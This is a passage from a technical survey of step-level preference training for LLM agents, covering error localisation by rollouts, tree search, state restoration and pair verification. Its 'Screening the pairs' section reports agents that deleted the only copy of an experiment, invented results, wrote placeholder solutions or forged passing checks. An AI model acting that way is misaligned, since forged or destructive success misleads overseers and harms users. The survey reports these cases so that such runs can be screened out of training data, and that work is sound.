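4. Average the final rewards for each action. Count the agent's action as an error if its average is lower by more than a threshold $\tau$ and the agent's own run also ended with a lower reward than the expert's.

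In symbols, with $a^E_t$ for the expert's action and $\hat a_t$ for the agent's, the first condition is

$$\hat Q(h_t, a^E_t) - \hat Q(h_t, \hat a_t) > \tau, \qquad \hat Q(h_t, a) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the final reward of rollout $i$. The left side estimates the gain $G_t$ defined earlier, with the fine-tuned agent finishing both branches. At the last step of a run there is nothing left to sample, so IPR uses the actual reward.

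Xiong and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 for household tasks, 0.1 for database queries and 0.01 for WebShop. Household tasks return only pass or fail, so averages over five rollouts move in steps of 0.2, and the agent's action has to do worse by at least three rollouts to meet the threshold. At the WebShop threshold, almost any difference counts, including many that are noise.

Because IPR follows an expert's run, a better action is always available when the agent makes a mistake. But IPR tests the agent only in situations that the expert reached. If the agent tends to get into bad situations that an expert avoids, IPR never examines what it does there.

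To check the scores' accuracy, Xiong and colleagues compared them with a rule that rates each WebShop page by the best purchase still available from it. The two agreed on the order of up to 82% of the pairs. The strongest scorer, a 13-billion-parameter model, gave the best results, and taking more than five samples helped little. However, this test used a threshold of 0.35, which excluded close pairs that the training threshold of 0.01 allowed, so the training pairs were probably ordered less accurately. Some disagreements may not be mistakes, though, because the best purchase still available may not be the one this agent is likely to make.

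Xiong and colleagues say IPR takes about three times as long to train as ETO, but in their WebShop timings it took about twice as long. Three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours, ETO took 2.5 hours and plain fine-tuning took 1 hour. The tasks are short, with at most ten turns, and the models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion parameters) date from 2023 and 2024. A current model would finish more tasks and so give clearer scores, but it would also be doing longer tasks. Li and colleagues consider sampling from every step too computationally demanding on complex tasks, and re-run only from steps that a judge has picked out.

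A trained model can replace some of the sampling. Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 scored WebShop actions to predict an action's score without rollouts. Across three agents, using the predicted scores preserved 38% to 76% of IPR's improvement over ETO.

### How many rollouts a drop requires

In the teapot run, a better agent might succeed 60% of the time from the list of teapots, before step 6, and 20% of the time after opening the one that is too small. Five rollouts from each point would rank the two points correctly about 86% of the time, tie them 10% of the time, and reverse them 4% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes.

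Now suppose the step is less harmful and lowers the chance from 60% to 45%. Five rollouts give the right order only 57% of the time. To find how many would be enough, write $p$ and $q$ for the two chances. The difference between the two estimates has mean $p - q$ and variance $[p(1-p) + q(1-q)]/N$. It will be positive about 95% of the time if its mean is at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires

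$$N \ge \frac{1.645^2\,[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}.$$

For 60% and 45%, this is $2.71 \times 0.4875 / 0.0225$, or 59 rollouts from each point. The formula ignores ties, and counting a tie as a failure raises the number to about 65. The drop from 60% to 20% requires about 10. Because the drop is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of rollouts.

| Chance before and after the step | Rollouts from each point | Right order (%) | Tie (%) | Reversed (%) |
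|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 5 | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| 60% and 45% | 5 | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| 60% and 45% | 30 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 60% and 45% | 65 | 95 | 2 | 3 |

These figures apply when the developer already knows which step to test. Scanning a whole run is harder, because every comparison is another chance for a false alarm. If the agent's true chance of success stays at 50% throughout a stretch of the run, two neighbouring estimates from five rollouts each will still show a drop of 60 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. A 30-step run has 29 such comparisons, so a full scan could easily turn up one or two large drops where nothing went wrong.

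A full scan also takes a lot of computation. Five rollouts before each of 30 steps make 150 rollouts. If each one ends at step 30, they contain 2,325 steps in total, about as many as 78 complete runs. The developer could use the same computation to make 78 fresh attempts and use the successes for RFT. With 65 rollouts per point, the scan would take as much computation as about 1,000 complete runs.

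Concentrating the rollouts is better. If a judge has flagged one step, 150 rollouts allow 75 on each side, enough to detect even the 15-point drop about 96% of the time. The number of rollouts can also vary with the difficulty of the comparison. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which scores steps in mathematical solutions, uses between 6 and 32 per step.

### Binary search for the first wrong step

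Binary search avoids most of the scan. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find the first error in wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Its method, OmegaPRM, cuts a solution in half and has the model complete the first half eight times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all eight fail, the error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. The method repeats this until one step is left.

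For a 30-step run, this takes at most five tests, or 40 rollouts at eight per test, compared with 240 for a full scan at eight per point. The number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the run's length. OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts and searches the failed ones for further errors. With both techniques, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million step labels on a budget that gave 200,000 when they scored every step separately.

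The search assumes that once a run has become hopeless, it stays hopeless. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on training web agents, proves this for the case where "hopeless" means that no sequence of actions could still succeed. The proof requires that the environment respond predictably, the number of steps be limited, and the task be solvable at the start. If some sequence of actions leads to success after step 10, then the run could also have succeeded from before step 10, by taking the recorded step 10 and then following that sequence. A run can therefore never go from hopeless to solvable, and every failed run has exactly one step at which it became hopeless.

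But the rollouts test only whether this particular agent succeeds at least once in eight tries, which can mislead the search in two ways.

The search can miss a serious error if the agent sometimes recovers from it. In the teapot run, the agent still succeeds 20% of the time after step 6. With eight rollouts, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, so the search will usually treat the first six steps as correct and look for the error in later steps. More rollouts make this worse, because they are more likely to include a lucky recovery. Binary search therefore finds a step close to the point of no return, which in the coding runs described above was typically 19 steps after the decisive error.

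The search can also stop at an error that the agent repaired. Suppose the agent seldom notices a wrong price filter, so it succeeds only 5% of the time while the filter is wrong. In this run, it did notice and reset the filter at step 5. If the search tests the run after step 4, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail. If they do, the search moves to the first four steps and never reaches the wrong teapot at step 6.

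These problems matter less in short mathematical solutions, where one wrong line often invalidates everything after it. For agents, a developer could test whether the success rate has fallen below half its starting value, instead of whether it has reached zero. This catches recoverable errors, but it takes more rollouts per test and still assumes that the success rate doesn't rise again.

Binary search is a sound choice when the goal is to find the point of no return itself. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) uses it to find the first irrecoverable step in failed runs with tool calls. To stay within a fixed number of rollouts, the method searches only one failed run per training cycle, the one in which the model's uncertainty rose most between its first response and its tool calls.

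### Trees that branch at shared states

A developer can also branch while collecting the data, instead of returning to failed runs afterwards. This produces a tree of attempts in which the agent tries several actions from the same state, and comparing those actions gives preference pairs directly.

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, built such trees for web agents with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs. At each page, the agent proposes several actions. The search picks the action with the highest value of

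$$\hat Q(h_t, a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h_t)}{1 + N(h_{t+1})}},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the action's average result so far, $N$ counts visits to a page and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has seldom tried. The agent takes the chosen action and finishes the task, and the result updates the averages of every action along the path. The model also ranks the proposed actions by how useful they look. Agent Q mixes this ranking with the measured average and makes a pair from any two actions whose mixed scores differ by more than a threshold.

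Putta and colleagues tested this on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, with a 70-billion-parameter model. RFT reached a 67.2% success rate and whole-run DPO 71.8%. Pairs from the tree reached 75.2% when the scores came only from measured results, and 81.7% when they included the ranking. Adding the ranking thus helped almost twice as much as switching from whole-run pairs to measured tree values. Sampling error may explain this, because the search spends most of its visits on promising actions and the score of a bad action can rest on one or two rollouts. A vision model also decided which bookings counted as successful, so even the measured results depended partly on a model's judgment.

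On WebShop, the same method beat whole-run DPO by 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, which average 6.8 steps, compared with 13.9 on OpenTable. Whole-run pairs dilute the error less in short runs, so there is less for the tree to improve.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measure of what shared states contribute. The researchers branched from successful runs by restoring states at various depths and having an expert model try different actions and finish each attempt. DPO on the resulting comparisons beat DPO on comparisons between separately sampled runs by 8 points in one puzzle environment and 16 in another. Separate runs of a task soon diverge, so 79.3% of the comparisons made without branching fell in the first fifth of a run,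 while 56.4% of those made with branching fell in the second half. A developer who relies on chance overlaps between runs will therefore have few examples of late decisions.

If a developer can't restart the task, merging recorded runs is a substitute. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined separate web runs into a tree, treating two pages as the same state if their addresses matched and either their screenshots or the actions since the last change of address also matched. Merging showed that 38.7% of whole-run labels in the raw runs conflicted on one dataset and 27.0% on another, for example because the same click on the same page appeared in both a success and a failure. With a training method that labels individual steps as good or bad, using the tree to remove these conflicts raised the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4% on the first dataset and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the second.

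However, merging doesn't measure the chance of success. Chen and colleagues rank the actions at each shared page by a hand-designed score, which rewards short routes to the goal and effective actions and penalises going in circles. Two visits to the same page may also differ in ways that don't appear in a screenshot, such as what the agent has read or what is in the basket. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) takes this history into account by merging two states if the model gives similar probabilities to actions from both, estimated from 16 sampled actions. This test can still merge states wrongly if an important difference between them doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

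### Restoring the state

Every method that restarts a run from the middle has to restore the task exactly as it was at that point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into what it knows and what it has changed in the world. Cutting the history short restores the first part, since it is only text, but whether the second can be restored depends on what the agent did.

Returning a coding agent to an earlier point requires restoring the memory of its running programs as well as its files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this memory can include the contents of files the programs have read. If the developer rolls back only the files, a running program may act on contents that no longer exist. Many agent systems reset the files with the version-control tool Git, which leaves the programs' memory unchanged. Without a full snapshot, the safe way to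 recover that memory is to restart everything and repeat every earlier action.

Dong and colleagues found that copying the files back and repeating the actions took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it spent on the repeated actions. At that speed, the 150 restores of a full scan take 35 minutes for one failed run. Two existing systems that save the whole virtual machine took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds per restore. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot and restores in about 2 milliseconds. With restores this fast, the length of a scan depends mainly on how long the model takes to finish the rollouts.

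Repeating actions can also lead to a different state. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate phone and computer interfaces, where loading times and animations can change the effect of the same clicks. They restored saved snapshots instead of repeating the actions, which also cut the time to recover a ten-step history from 15.7 to 3.0 seconds in one environment and from 11.3 to 3.2 in the other. But a snapshot covers only the developer's own machine, so any outside service the task involves may have changed since the snapshot was taken.

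### Live websites and chance events

A developer usually can't restore a live website to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues list rate limits and login requirements among the obstacles to repeated attempts. These obstacles are why most reinforcement learning for web agents takes place on simulated sites. Putta and colleagues also warn that an agent exploring on its own can make hard-to-reverse mistakes with payments and messages.

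*WebOperator* (2025), a tree-search system for web agents, checks for actions that can't be undone before taking them. It treats requests that create, change or delete data on the server as a strong sign of such an action. Once the agent has taken one, the system discards every earlier state and continues the search from the current one. This keeps the search valid but rules out comparing the chance of success before and after the action. To make that comparison, a developer has to run the task in a copy of the site or collect the rollouts before the agent takes the action.

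Chance events cause a subtler error. If a search engine returns poor results once by bad luck, the agent's chance of success falls, although the query may have been a good one. In a random environment, the value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow:

$$Q(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(h_t, a_t, o_t)\big].$$

Restarting after the recorded observation measures how the agent does after only one of the responses the environment could have given, rather than the average over all of them. To separate a bad action from bad luck, the developer has to restart before the action, repeat it in each rollout and let the environment respond again. Otherwise a preference pair may teach the agent to avoid a sensible action that happened to turn out badly.

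### When every continuation fails

Re-running can't find a drop in the success rate if the agent almost never succeeds from any point. Suppose it solves a task 2% of the time from the start. It then needs 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. With only five rollouts per point, the estimated success rate will usually be zero both before and after the error. This is a serious limitation because the tasks that are hardest for the agent produce the most failed runs.

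The developer can estimate the chance of success at the start without any extra runs, using the share of the original attempts that succeeded. If none of ten attempts succeeded, a scan is unlikely to be worth the compute. Luo and colleagues filtered out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model before they began searching.

Some of these tasks are still usable. A partial score, like WebShop's, can fall even when no rollout succeeds completely. A stronger model can finish the rollouts, as in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, but the result shows what that model could recover from. For tasks that the agent sometimes solves, Chai and colleagues work backwards along an expert's successful run. The agent starts near the end, where it is most likely to succeed, and moves to an earlier point once more than 75% of its attempts succeed.

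For tasks the agent rarely solves, Chai and colleagues train it on single steps, chosen by how much its sampled actions disagree. At each point in an expert's run, they sample eight responses and calculate the probability that two of them lead to different actions. Where the agent is undecided, it may have something to learn even if every attempt fails. In the phone environment, training only on high-disagreement points used about a fifth of the samples and reached 48.8% success on new tasks, compared with 50.0% for training on every point. Disagreement shows only that the agent is unsure. An agent that makes the same mistake every time shows no disagreement, so finding that mistake still takes a judge or a stronger model.

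## Building the preference pair

Locating the error gives the developer the history up to that point and the action to reject. A step-level pair also needs a better action from the same point, which the failed run doesn't contain. The developer has to obtain one elsewhere and verify that it is better.

### From a failed run to a verified pair

Critical step optimization (CSO), from Li and colleagues, does both. Their agent is an 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on successful runs, that answers questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. One round of CSO has six stages:

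1. Run the agent on its training tasks and keep the failed runs.
2. At every step of a failed run, show an expert model the history and sample five alternative actions from it.
3. Have a judge score the agent's own action and each alternative from 0 to 1.
4. Treat the step as a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
5. Restart the run from each alternative that scored above 0.65, and let the agent finish the task.
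6. If the new run succeeds, keep a pair with the alternative as the chosen action and the original action as the rejected one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both the expert and the judge. The agent finishes the branches itself because the expert might propose a query whose results the agent couldn't interpret. Such a proposal usually fails the check, so it seldom reaches the training data.

The judge's rubric gives 35% of the score to correct code, 25% to relevance, 20% to building on earlier steps, 15% to using the available information and 5% to clear reasoning. The prompt describes scores of 0.40 to 0.49 as poor and 0.60 to 0.69 as acceptable, so a candidate step has a poor action and at least one acceptable alternative.

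These weights make the judge more likely to flag errors in the code than errors of direction. Suppose an action has flawless code but addresses the wrong part of the task, which earns 0.25 for relevance, and is middling otherwise. If the judge applies the weights literally, the action scores about 0.61, far above the 0.45 limit, and CSO never tests an alternative to it. This is a gap because agents often fail after committing to a wrong diagnosis in a step that looks harmless. When Li and colleagues sorted a sample of candidate steps by hand, 26% were tool errors such as badly worded queries, 25% were reasoning errors and only 13% were misunderstandings of the task.

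The exact thresholds seem to matter little. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 instead, the trained agent answered one fewer of the 103 questions. Li and colleagues call these thresholds tighter and report slightly fewer candidates, but under their rule there should be more, since every step that meets the original thresholds also meets these.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

Li and colleagues tested variants of CSO on the 103 text questions from GAIA and averaged three runs. The agent answered 35.9% of the questions correctly before CSO training.

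| Variant | Pairs | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 671 | 49.5 |
| No judge, rollouts only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| No rollouts, judge only | 4,126 | 43.6 |
| Both actions from the expert | not reported | 46.6 |
| Both actions from the agent | not reported | 42.7 |
| Three alternatives per step | not reported | 46.6 |
| Seven alternatives per step | not reported | 49.6 |

With so few questions, the one-point differences mean nothing and the three-point differences are weak evidence. The six-point drop without rollouts is stronger, and it is the main evidence for verification. However, the unverified set is also six times larger than the verified one, so the same number of passes over the data updates the model about six times as often. Training on 671 randomly chosen unverified pairs would separate the effect of size from that of quality, but Li and colleagues don't report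 that test.

Removing the judge left the score almost unchanged and nearly tripled the number of pairs. The judge is still useful because it saves rollouts. Without it, the developer has to test every alternative at every step of every failed run.

The best pairs combined an expert's successful action with the agent's own failed one. Pairs made only from the expert's actions did slightly worse, perhaps because they taught the agent to avoid mistakes it rarely made. Pairs made only from the agent's actions did worst, but they still raised the score by almost seven points. A developer without a stronger model to propose actions could therefore use the agent's own alternatives, although this test still relied on Claude as the judge.

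An open model can also serve as the expert. On the 39 easiest questions, the agent's score rose from 46.2% to 56.4% with Qwen3-235B as the expert and to 61.5% with Claude. The quality of the judge also matters. Using GPT-4.1 to score the steps lowered the result on these questions from 61.5% to 53.3%.

Of the 4,126 pairs the judge approved, 671, or 16%, survived verification. Li and colleagues cite this figure as the share of steps in a run at which CSO requires supervision, but it is a share of pairs, and they do not report how many steps the failed runs contained. The true share of steps is probably smaller, because the judge had already passed over many steps before verification began.

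Li and colleagues counted the tokens needed to build one round of pairs, excluding those spent on sampling the agent's runs. Step-level DPO that relies on the judge's scores alone used about 141 million. CSO used about 168 million, or 1.19 times as many, and ETO used 212 million because it samples complete expert runs. The count for CSO lists the judge's scoring and the rollouts, but not the five expert alternatives generated at every step. Those could add many tokens, since a commercial model has to read the history and write five actions each time.

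### Lucky verification

CSO counts a pair as verified if the agent succeeds once after taking the alternative. One success shows that the agent can succeed from there, but not that the alternative made success more likely.

Suppose the original action was harmless, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time from that point whichever action it takes. If all five alternatives reach the rollout stage, the chance that at least one succeeds is

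$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 0.83.$$

CSO would then label a harmless action as the rejected half of a pair 83% of the time. The chance rises as more alternatives are sampled, reaching 92% with seven.

A success rate of 30% is plausible because Rahman and colleagues saw agents solve the task in close to that share of the runs that contained a mistake. That share is an average over many tasks, and a task the agent has just failed is probably harder for it than most. But even with a success rate of 10%, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five branches succeeds by luck.

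CSO's results don't rule out this problem. If each of the 4,126 judge-approved pairs received one rollout, about one rollout in six succeeded. An agent that solves one in six of its failed tasks on a second attempt would produce as many "verified" pairs even if the alternative actions were no better than the originals. The judge's scores make it unlikely that none of the alternatives were better, but the better results with verified pairs don't rule out that some weren't. Verification also removes tasks that are far beyond the agent's ability, and pairs from the remaining tasks may be more useful whether or not the chosen action caused the success.

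The missing control is a set of fresh rollouts from the original action. The recorded failure can't serve as the control because the developer selected that run for having failed. The developer should restore the state just before the step, take the original action again, let the agent finish, and repeat this as many times as for the alternative. The difference between the two success rates estimates the gain $G_t$ when the agent itself is the policy that continues the run.

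The table compares CSO's rule with a stricter one, under which a pair passes only if the alternative succeeds in at least three more rollouts out of five than the original action. For CSO's rule, the table assumes that all five alternatives are equally likely to succeed.

| Chance of success, original and alternative | Passes CSO's rule (%) | Passes the stricter rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 83 | 4 |
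| 20% and 60% | 99 | 38 |
| 5% and 90% | over 99 | 97 |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the pairs that pass by chance and keeps nearly all those with a large gain, but it loses most pairs with a moderate gain. Using ten rollouts on each side and requiring a margin of four keeps 61% of the moderate-gain pairs and still passes only 4% of the harmless steps. When failed runs are plentiful, losing some good pairs is better than training on false ones.

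To save computation, a developer can give each alternative one rollout, as CSO does, and run the control only for those that succeed. The comparison must exclude this first success, because the developer used it to select the alternative. With five new rollouts for each alternative and five for its control, CSO's 671 pairs would need 6,710 rollouts on top of the roughly 4,100 in the first check.

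In CSO, the chosen action always comes from the expert and the rejected one from the agent. Every false pair therefore trains the agent to imitate the expert's writing style and to avoid an action that did no harm. Because false pairs all favor the expert's style, their effects don't average out like random noise.

### Other sources for the two actions

A developer can also start from a successful run, which contains a good action at every step. Ko and colleagues do this in direct diversity optimization (DDO), which uses the expert's alternative branches described earlier. The original run's action and any alternatives that lead to success become chosen actions, while alternatives that lead to failure become rejected actions.

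This method needs no search for the error, but it has two weaknesses as a source of training pairs. The rejected actions are the expert's mistakes rather than the agent's, an arrangement that worked less well in CSO. Also, because a 122-billion-parameter expert finishes the branches for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, a successful branch may depend on skills the agent lacks.

DDO's main addition concerns states where several actions succeed. Ordinary DPO has no good label for two successful actions, and training that always favours one route can leave the agent with no alternative when that route is blocked. DDO gives such pairs a softer target. Let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the successful actions, rescaled to sum to one. The target distribution is

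$$q(j) \propto q_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the agent keeps its existing preferences among the successful actions, and with $\alpha = 0$ it should choose among them equally often. Ko and colleagues use 0.5. If the reference model splits 80% to 20% between two successful actions, the target split is then 67% to 33%. Pairs of a successful and a failed action use the ordinary DPO loss.

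On the same branches, DPO raised average success across three environments from 66% to 68%, while DDO reached 76%. DPO also reduced the variety of successful routes the agent found, while DDO increased it. Ko and colleagues then replaced one action in each of the agent's successful runs with a different valid action and let the agent continue. The DDO agent recovered 75.2% of the time and the DPO agent 69.7%. Training on good alternatives seems to help an agent recover when something goes wrong, although the difference is modest.

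The failed branches also mattered. DDO succeeded on 96% of tasks in two of the environments. An agent fine-tuned only on the successful branches succeeded on 64% after the same number of training steps, and on 72% after about seven times as many examples.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds pairs from recorded expert runs. At each of the expert's states, it samples four actions from the agent and discards any that can't be parsed or that match the expert's action, meaning the same tool with the same arguments. The expert's action is the chosen one, and the rejected one is the remaining sample to which the agent gives the highest probability. The agent never carries out the sampled actions, so the method needs no environment, snapshots or rollouts and takes less compute than methods that do.

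Chen and Yuille tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The model succeeded on 41.4% of tasks, compared with 21.7% after SFT and 40.0% after online reinforcement learning. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a reinforcement learning step took 13.6 times as long. The method also rewrites the training examples in several formats, but SFT with the same rewriting reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain here came from the comparison with the agent's likely mistakes. On a tool-use benchmark with a 2-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from rewriting, which alone raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%. The pairs added another 7.5 points.

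Agentic-DPO's main weakness is its assumption that an action is wrong if it differs from the expert's. Two search queries with different words may work equally well, and so may two polite replies to a customer. CSO can also mislabel a harmless action because of a lucky rollout, but Agentic-DPO doesn't test outcomes at all. Agentic-DPO should work best where each state has one correct tool call, and worst in open-ended search. It also trains only on states that the expert reached, so the agent gets no practice in situations created by its own errors. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limit and suggest online training for tasks that need exploration far beyond the expert's data.

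### Near misses make better rejected actions

A rejected action is most useful if the agent might really take it. Training away a wrong choice that the agent makes in 60% of attempts can change the outcome of most attempts, while training away a malformed command that it produces once in a thousand attempts can improve at most one in a thousand.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested the value of plausible errors on multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers and another on wrong ones. They then chose the option for which the first copy's log-probability most exceeded the second's. The first copy scored 66.3% alone, and the combination scored 81.2%. The combination did best when the second copy was trained on wrong options from the same questions. Training the second copy on text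 from an unrelated test raised the combined score only to about 70%.

In their measurements, training on correct answers made those answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones, whereas training on wrong answers taught the second copy to recognise them. This may explain the effect, though part of it may be specific to multiple-choice tests, because people may write the wrong options in a recognisable style that the model can learn.

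Di, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to the preference-pair setting in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write mathematical solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. These were the rejected responses in DPO, and the student's own correct solutions were the chosen ones. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

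| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

DPO with plausible errors worked better than DPO with ordinary ones for all three models, but it improved on no DPO by at most 0.6 points. The clearer lesson is therefore that training on obvious errors can make a model worse.

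The same paper shows the harm of training against solutions that may be correct. On a model without prior reinforcement learning, DPO with plausible wrong solutions raised the average on the mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the rejected solutions be wrong, the average fell to 27.0. The closer a rejected response is to a good one, the more carefully the developer has to check that it is worse. For agents, this is another reason to run the control from the original action.

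Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, train a second model, the failure agent, to generate near misses. They train it on pairs of failed runs, with the higher partial score marking the chosen run, so that it learns to fail by a smaller margin. They then pair expert runs, as chosen, with rejected runs drawn from the failure agent's runs and the main agent's own failures. They also pair better failures with worse ones.

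With a 7-billion-parameter model, Jung and colleagues' method earned an average reward of 64.1 on shopping, science and database tasks, compared with 58.3 for ETO. The extra model alone doesn't explain the gain, because the shopping reward fell from 66.7 to 62.8 when they replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained towards success. It is less certain that near misses caused the gain, because the method also produced more failures of every kind, and more varied ones. The share of runs that failed with a score above 0.6 rose from 5.4% to 14.1% on science tasks but only from 22.7% to 25.0% on shopping tasks.

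These pairs compare whole runs, so their main weakness is that they penalise good actions in the rejected run along with the mistakes. Near misses make this worse because most of their actions are good. In one example, the failure agent has to grow a lemon. It collects soil, plants the seeds and manages the greenhouse correctly, then fails on the final action after 60 steps. Using this as the rejected run lowers the probability of dozens of good actions along with the one mistake, whereas a step-level pair at the final action would penalise only the mistake. Near misses are therefore better suited to step-level pairs, if the developer can find the mistaken step.

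### One action or the whole continuation

A step-level pair can compare two single actions or the two runs from that step to the end. CSO compares single actions, so the mistake receives all of the downward push on the rejected response. Using the rest of the failed run as the rejected response and the rest of the successful branch as the chosen one brings back most of the dilution of whole-run pairs. Suppose a failed run has 20 steps and the mistake is at step 9. The loss then covers 12 of the failed run's actions, and the mistake receives about 8% of the downward push, only slightly more than the 5% it receives when the pair covers the whole run.

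A continuation shows how to follow up the better action. In CSO, the agent produced the continuation itself, so it already has some ability to do this. If an expert finished the branch, the continuation may contain skills the agent lacks. The developer can teach these skills by fine-tuning the agent on the successful continuation, while applying the preference loss only to the action where the two branches diverge.

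Some corrections take more than one action. An agent on the wrong product page has to go back before it can open the right product, and going back could just as well lead to another bad choice. In such cases, a segment of two or three actions is a reasonable compromise. It should end as soon as the two branches have reached clearly different situations.

A single action consists of free-text reasoning and a command, and the loss covers both. If the reasoning has 200 tokens and the command has ten, most of the training signal concerns how the two models reason and write. This is useful when the reasoning contains the mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis, but it is a distraction when the two pieces of reasoning differ mostly in style.

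### Screening the pairs

An outcome check can pass a run that nobody would want the agent to repeat. In one run that Rahman and colleagues collected, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. In another, the agent invented a result instead of computing it. Other agents wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test could catch them.

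An audit of the 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. These actions were rare, but verification may concentrate them in the preference data, because it removes honest branches that fail and keeps branches that pass by forging a result. The harmful action may also come several steps after the chosen one, in which case the pair doesn't reinforce the harmful action directly but credits the chosen action with a success that the agent faked.

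A developer should therefore check each pair for four faults before training:

- Harmful shortcuts. A judge should read the whole successful branch, not just the chosen action. Searching for suspicious commands isn't enough, since a scan of this kind missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit. For web agents, the judge should also look for visits to pages that publish the benchmark's answers. Li and colleagues tell their judge to penalise any action that trusts answer fields from public copies of the GAIA dataset, but that judge scores the alternatives before the rollout, so the agent could still take the shortcut later in the branch.
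- Hindsight leakage. If the model that proposes alternatives has seen the reference answer or the rest of the failed run, it may name a file or a fact that the agent had no way of knowing. The pair then trains the agent to guess. The expert in CSO sees only the history up to the step, which is the right arrangement. A judge that locates the error can still use the failing tests, as long as they stay out of the prompt for the alternatives. Any specific name, number or path in the chosen action should appear in the history or follow from it.
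- Duplicates. If the two actions contain the same command with different reasoning, the difference in outcome was probably luck. Ko and colleagues discard alternatives whose command matches one already tried at that state. Several successful alternatives at one step also produce several pairs with the same rejected action, which gives that step extra weight. Ko and colleagues scale the weights so that states with many branches don't dominate, and a simple limit on pairs per step would have a similar effect.
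- Style differences. If the expert writes every chosen action and the agent writes every rejected one, the loss can fall because the agent learns the expert's format or length. Chen and Yuille put both actions of a pair in the same format and vary that format between training steps. Without the variation, accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 88.0% on the standard tests but from 85.5% to 76.6% when the tests changed details such as tool names. One way to detect the problem is to train a small classifier to tell chosen from rejected actions without seeing the history. If it succeeds on most pairs, the agent can probably learn the same superficial differences.

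## Training on the pairs without damaging the agent

Training on a clean set of pairs can still make the agent worse, because the DPO loss can fall while the good action becomes less likely. Whether this happens depends on the loss, its settings and when training stops.

### The gradient of one pair

Take a pair from step $t$ of a failed run, with chosen action $a^+$, rejected action $a^-$ and shared history $h_t$. Suppose the trainer writes it as two partial runs that both begin with the first $t-1$ actions. Those actions have the same contexts in both runs, so they add the same amount to both shifts in the DPO loss and cancel in the subtraction. (Masking the history has the same effect.) What remains is

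$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h_t) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid h_t)\right],$$

where $w = \sigma\big(\beta\{s_\theta(h_t,a^-) - s_\theta(h_t,a^+)\}\big)$ is the weight of the pair, as before. The model still reads the history, but only the two actions receive a direct push. The same cancellation applies inside them. If both actions open with the same words, those words contribute nothing, and the gradient starts at the first token where the actions differ.

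The loss for a whole-run pair has a term for every action in both runs, while the loss for a pair of single actions, as in CSO, has terms for only the two actions compared. IPR's step-level pairs fall in between, because the steps before the error cancel but the rest of both runs still counts. Correct labels matter more with single-action pairs, since a wrong label applies the pair's entire update to a sound action.

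### Two ways to lower the same loss

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model gives the chosen action a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −8. Training starts from the reference model, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap between the shifts | Loss |
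|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −12 | −8 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First case | −11 | −10 | 1 − (−2) = 3 | 0.20 |
| Second case | −14 | −14 | −2 − (−6) = 4 | 0.13 |

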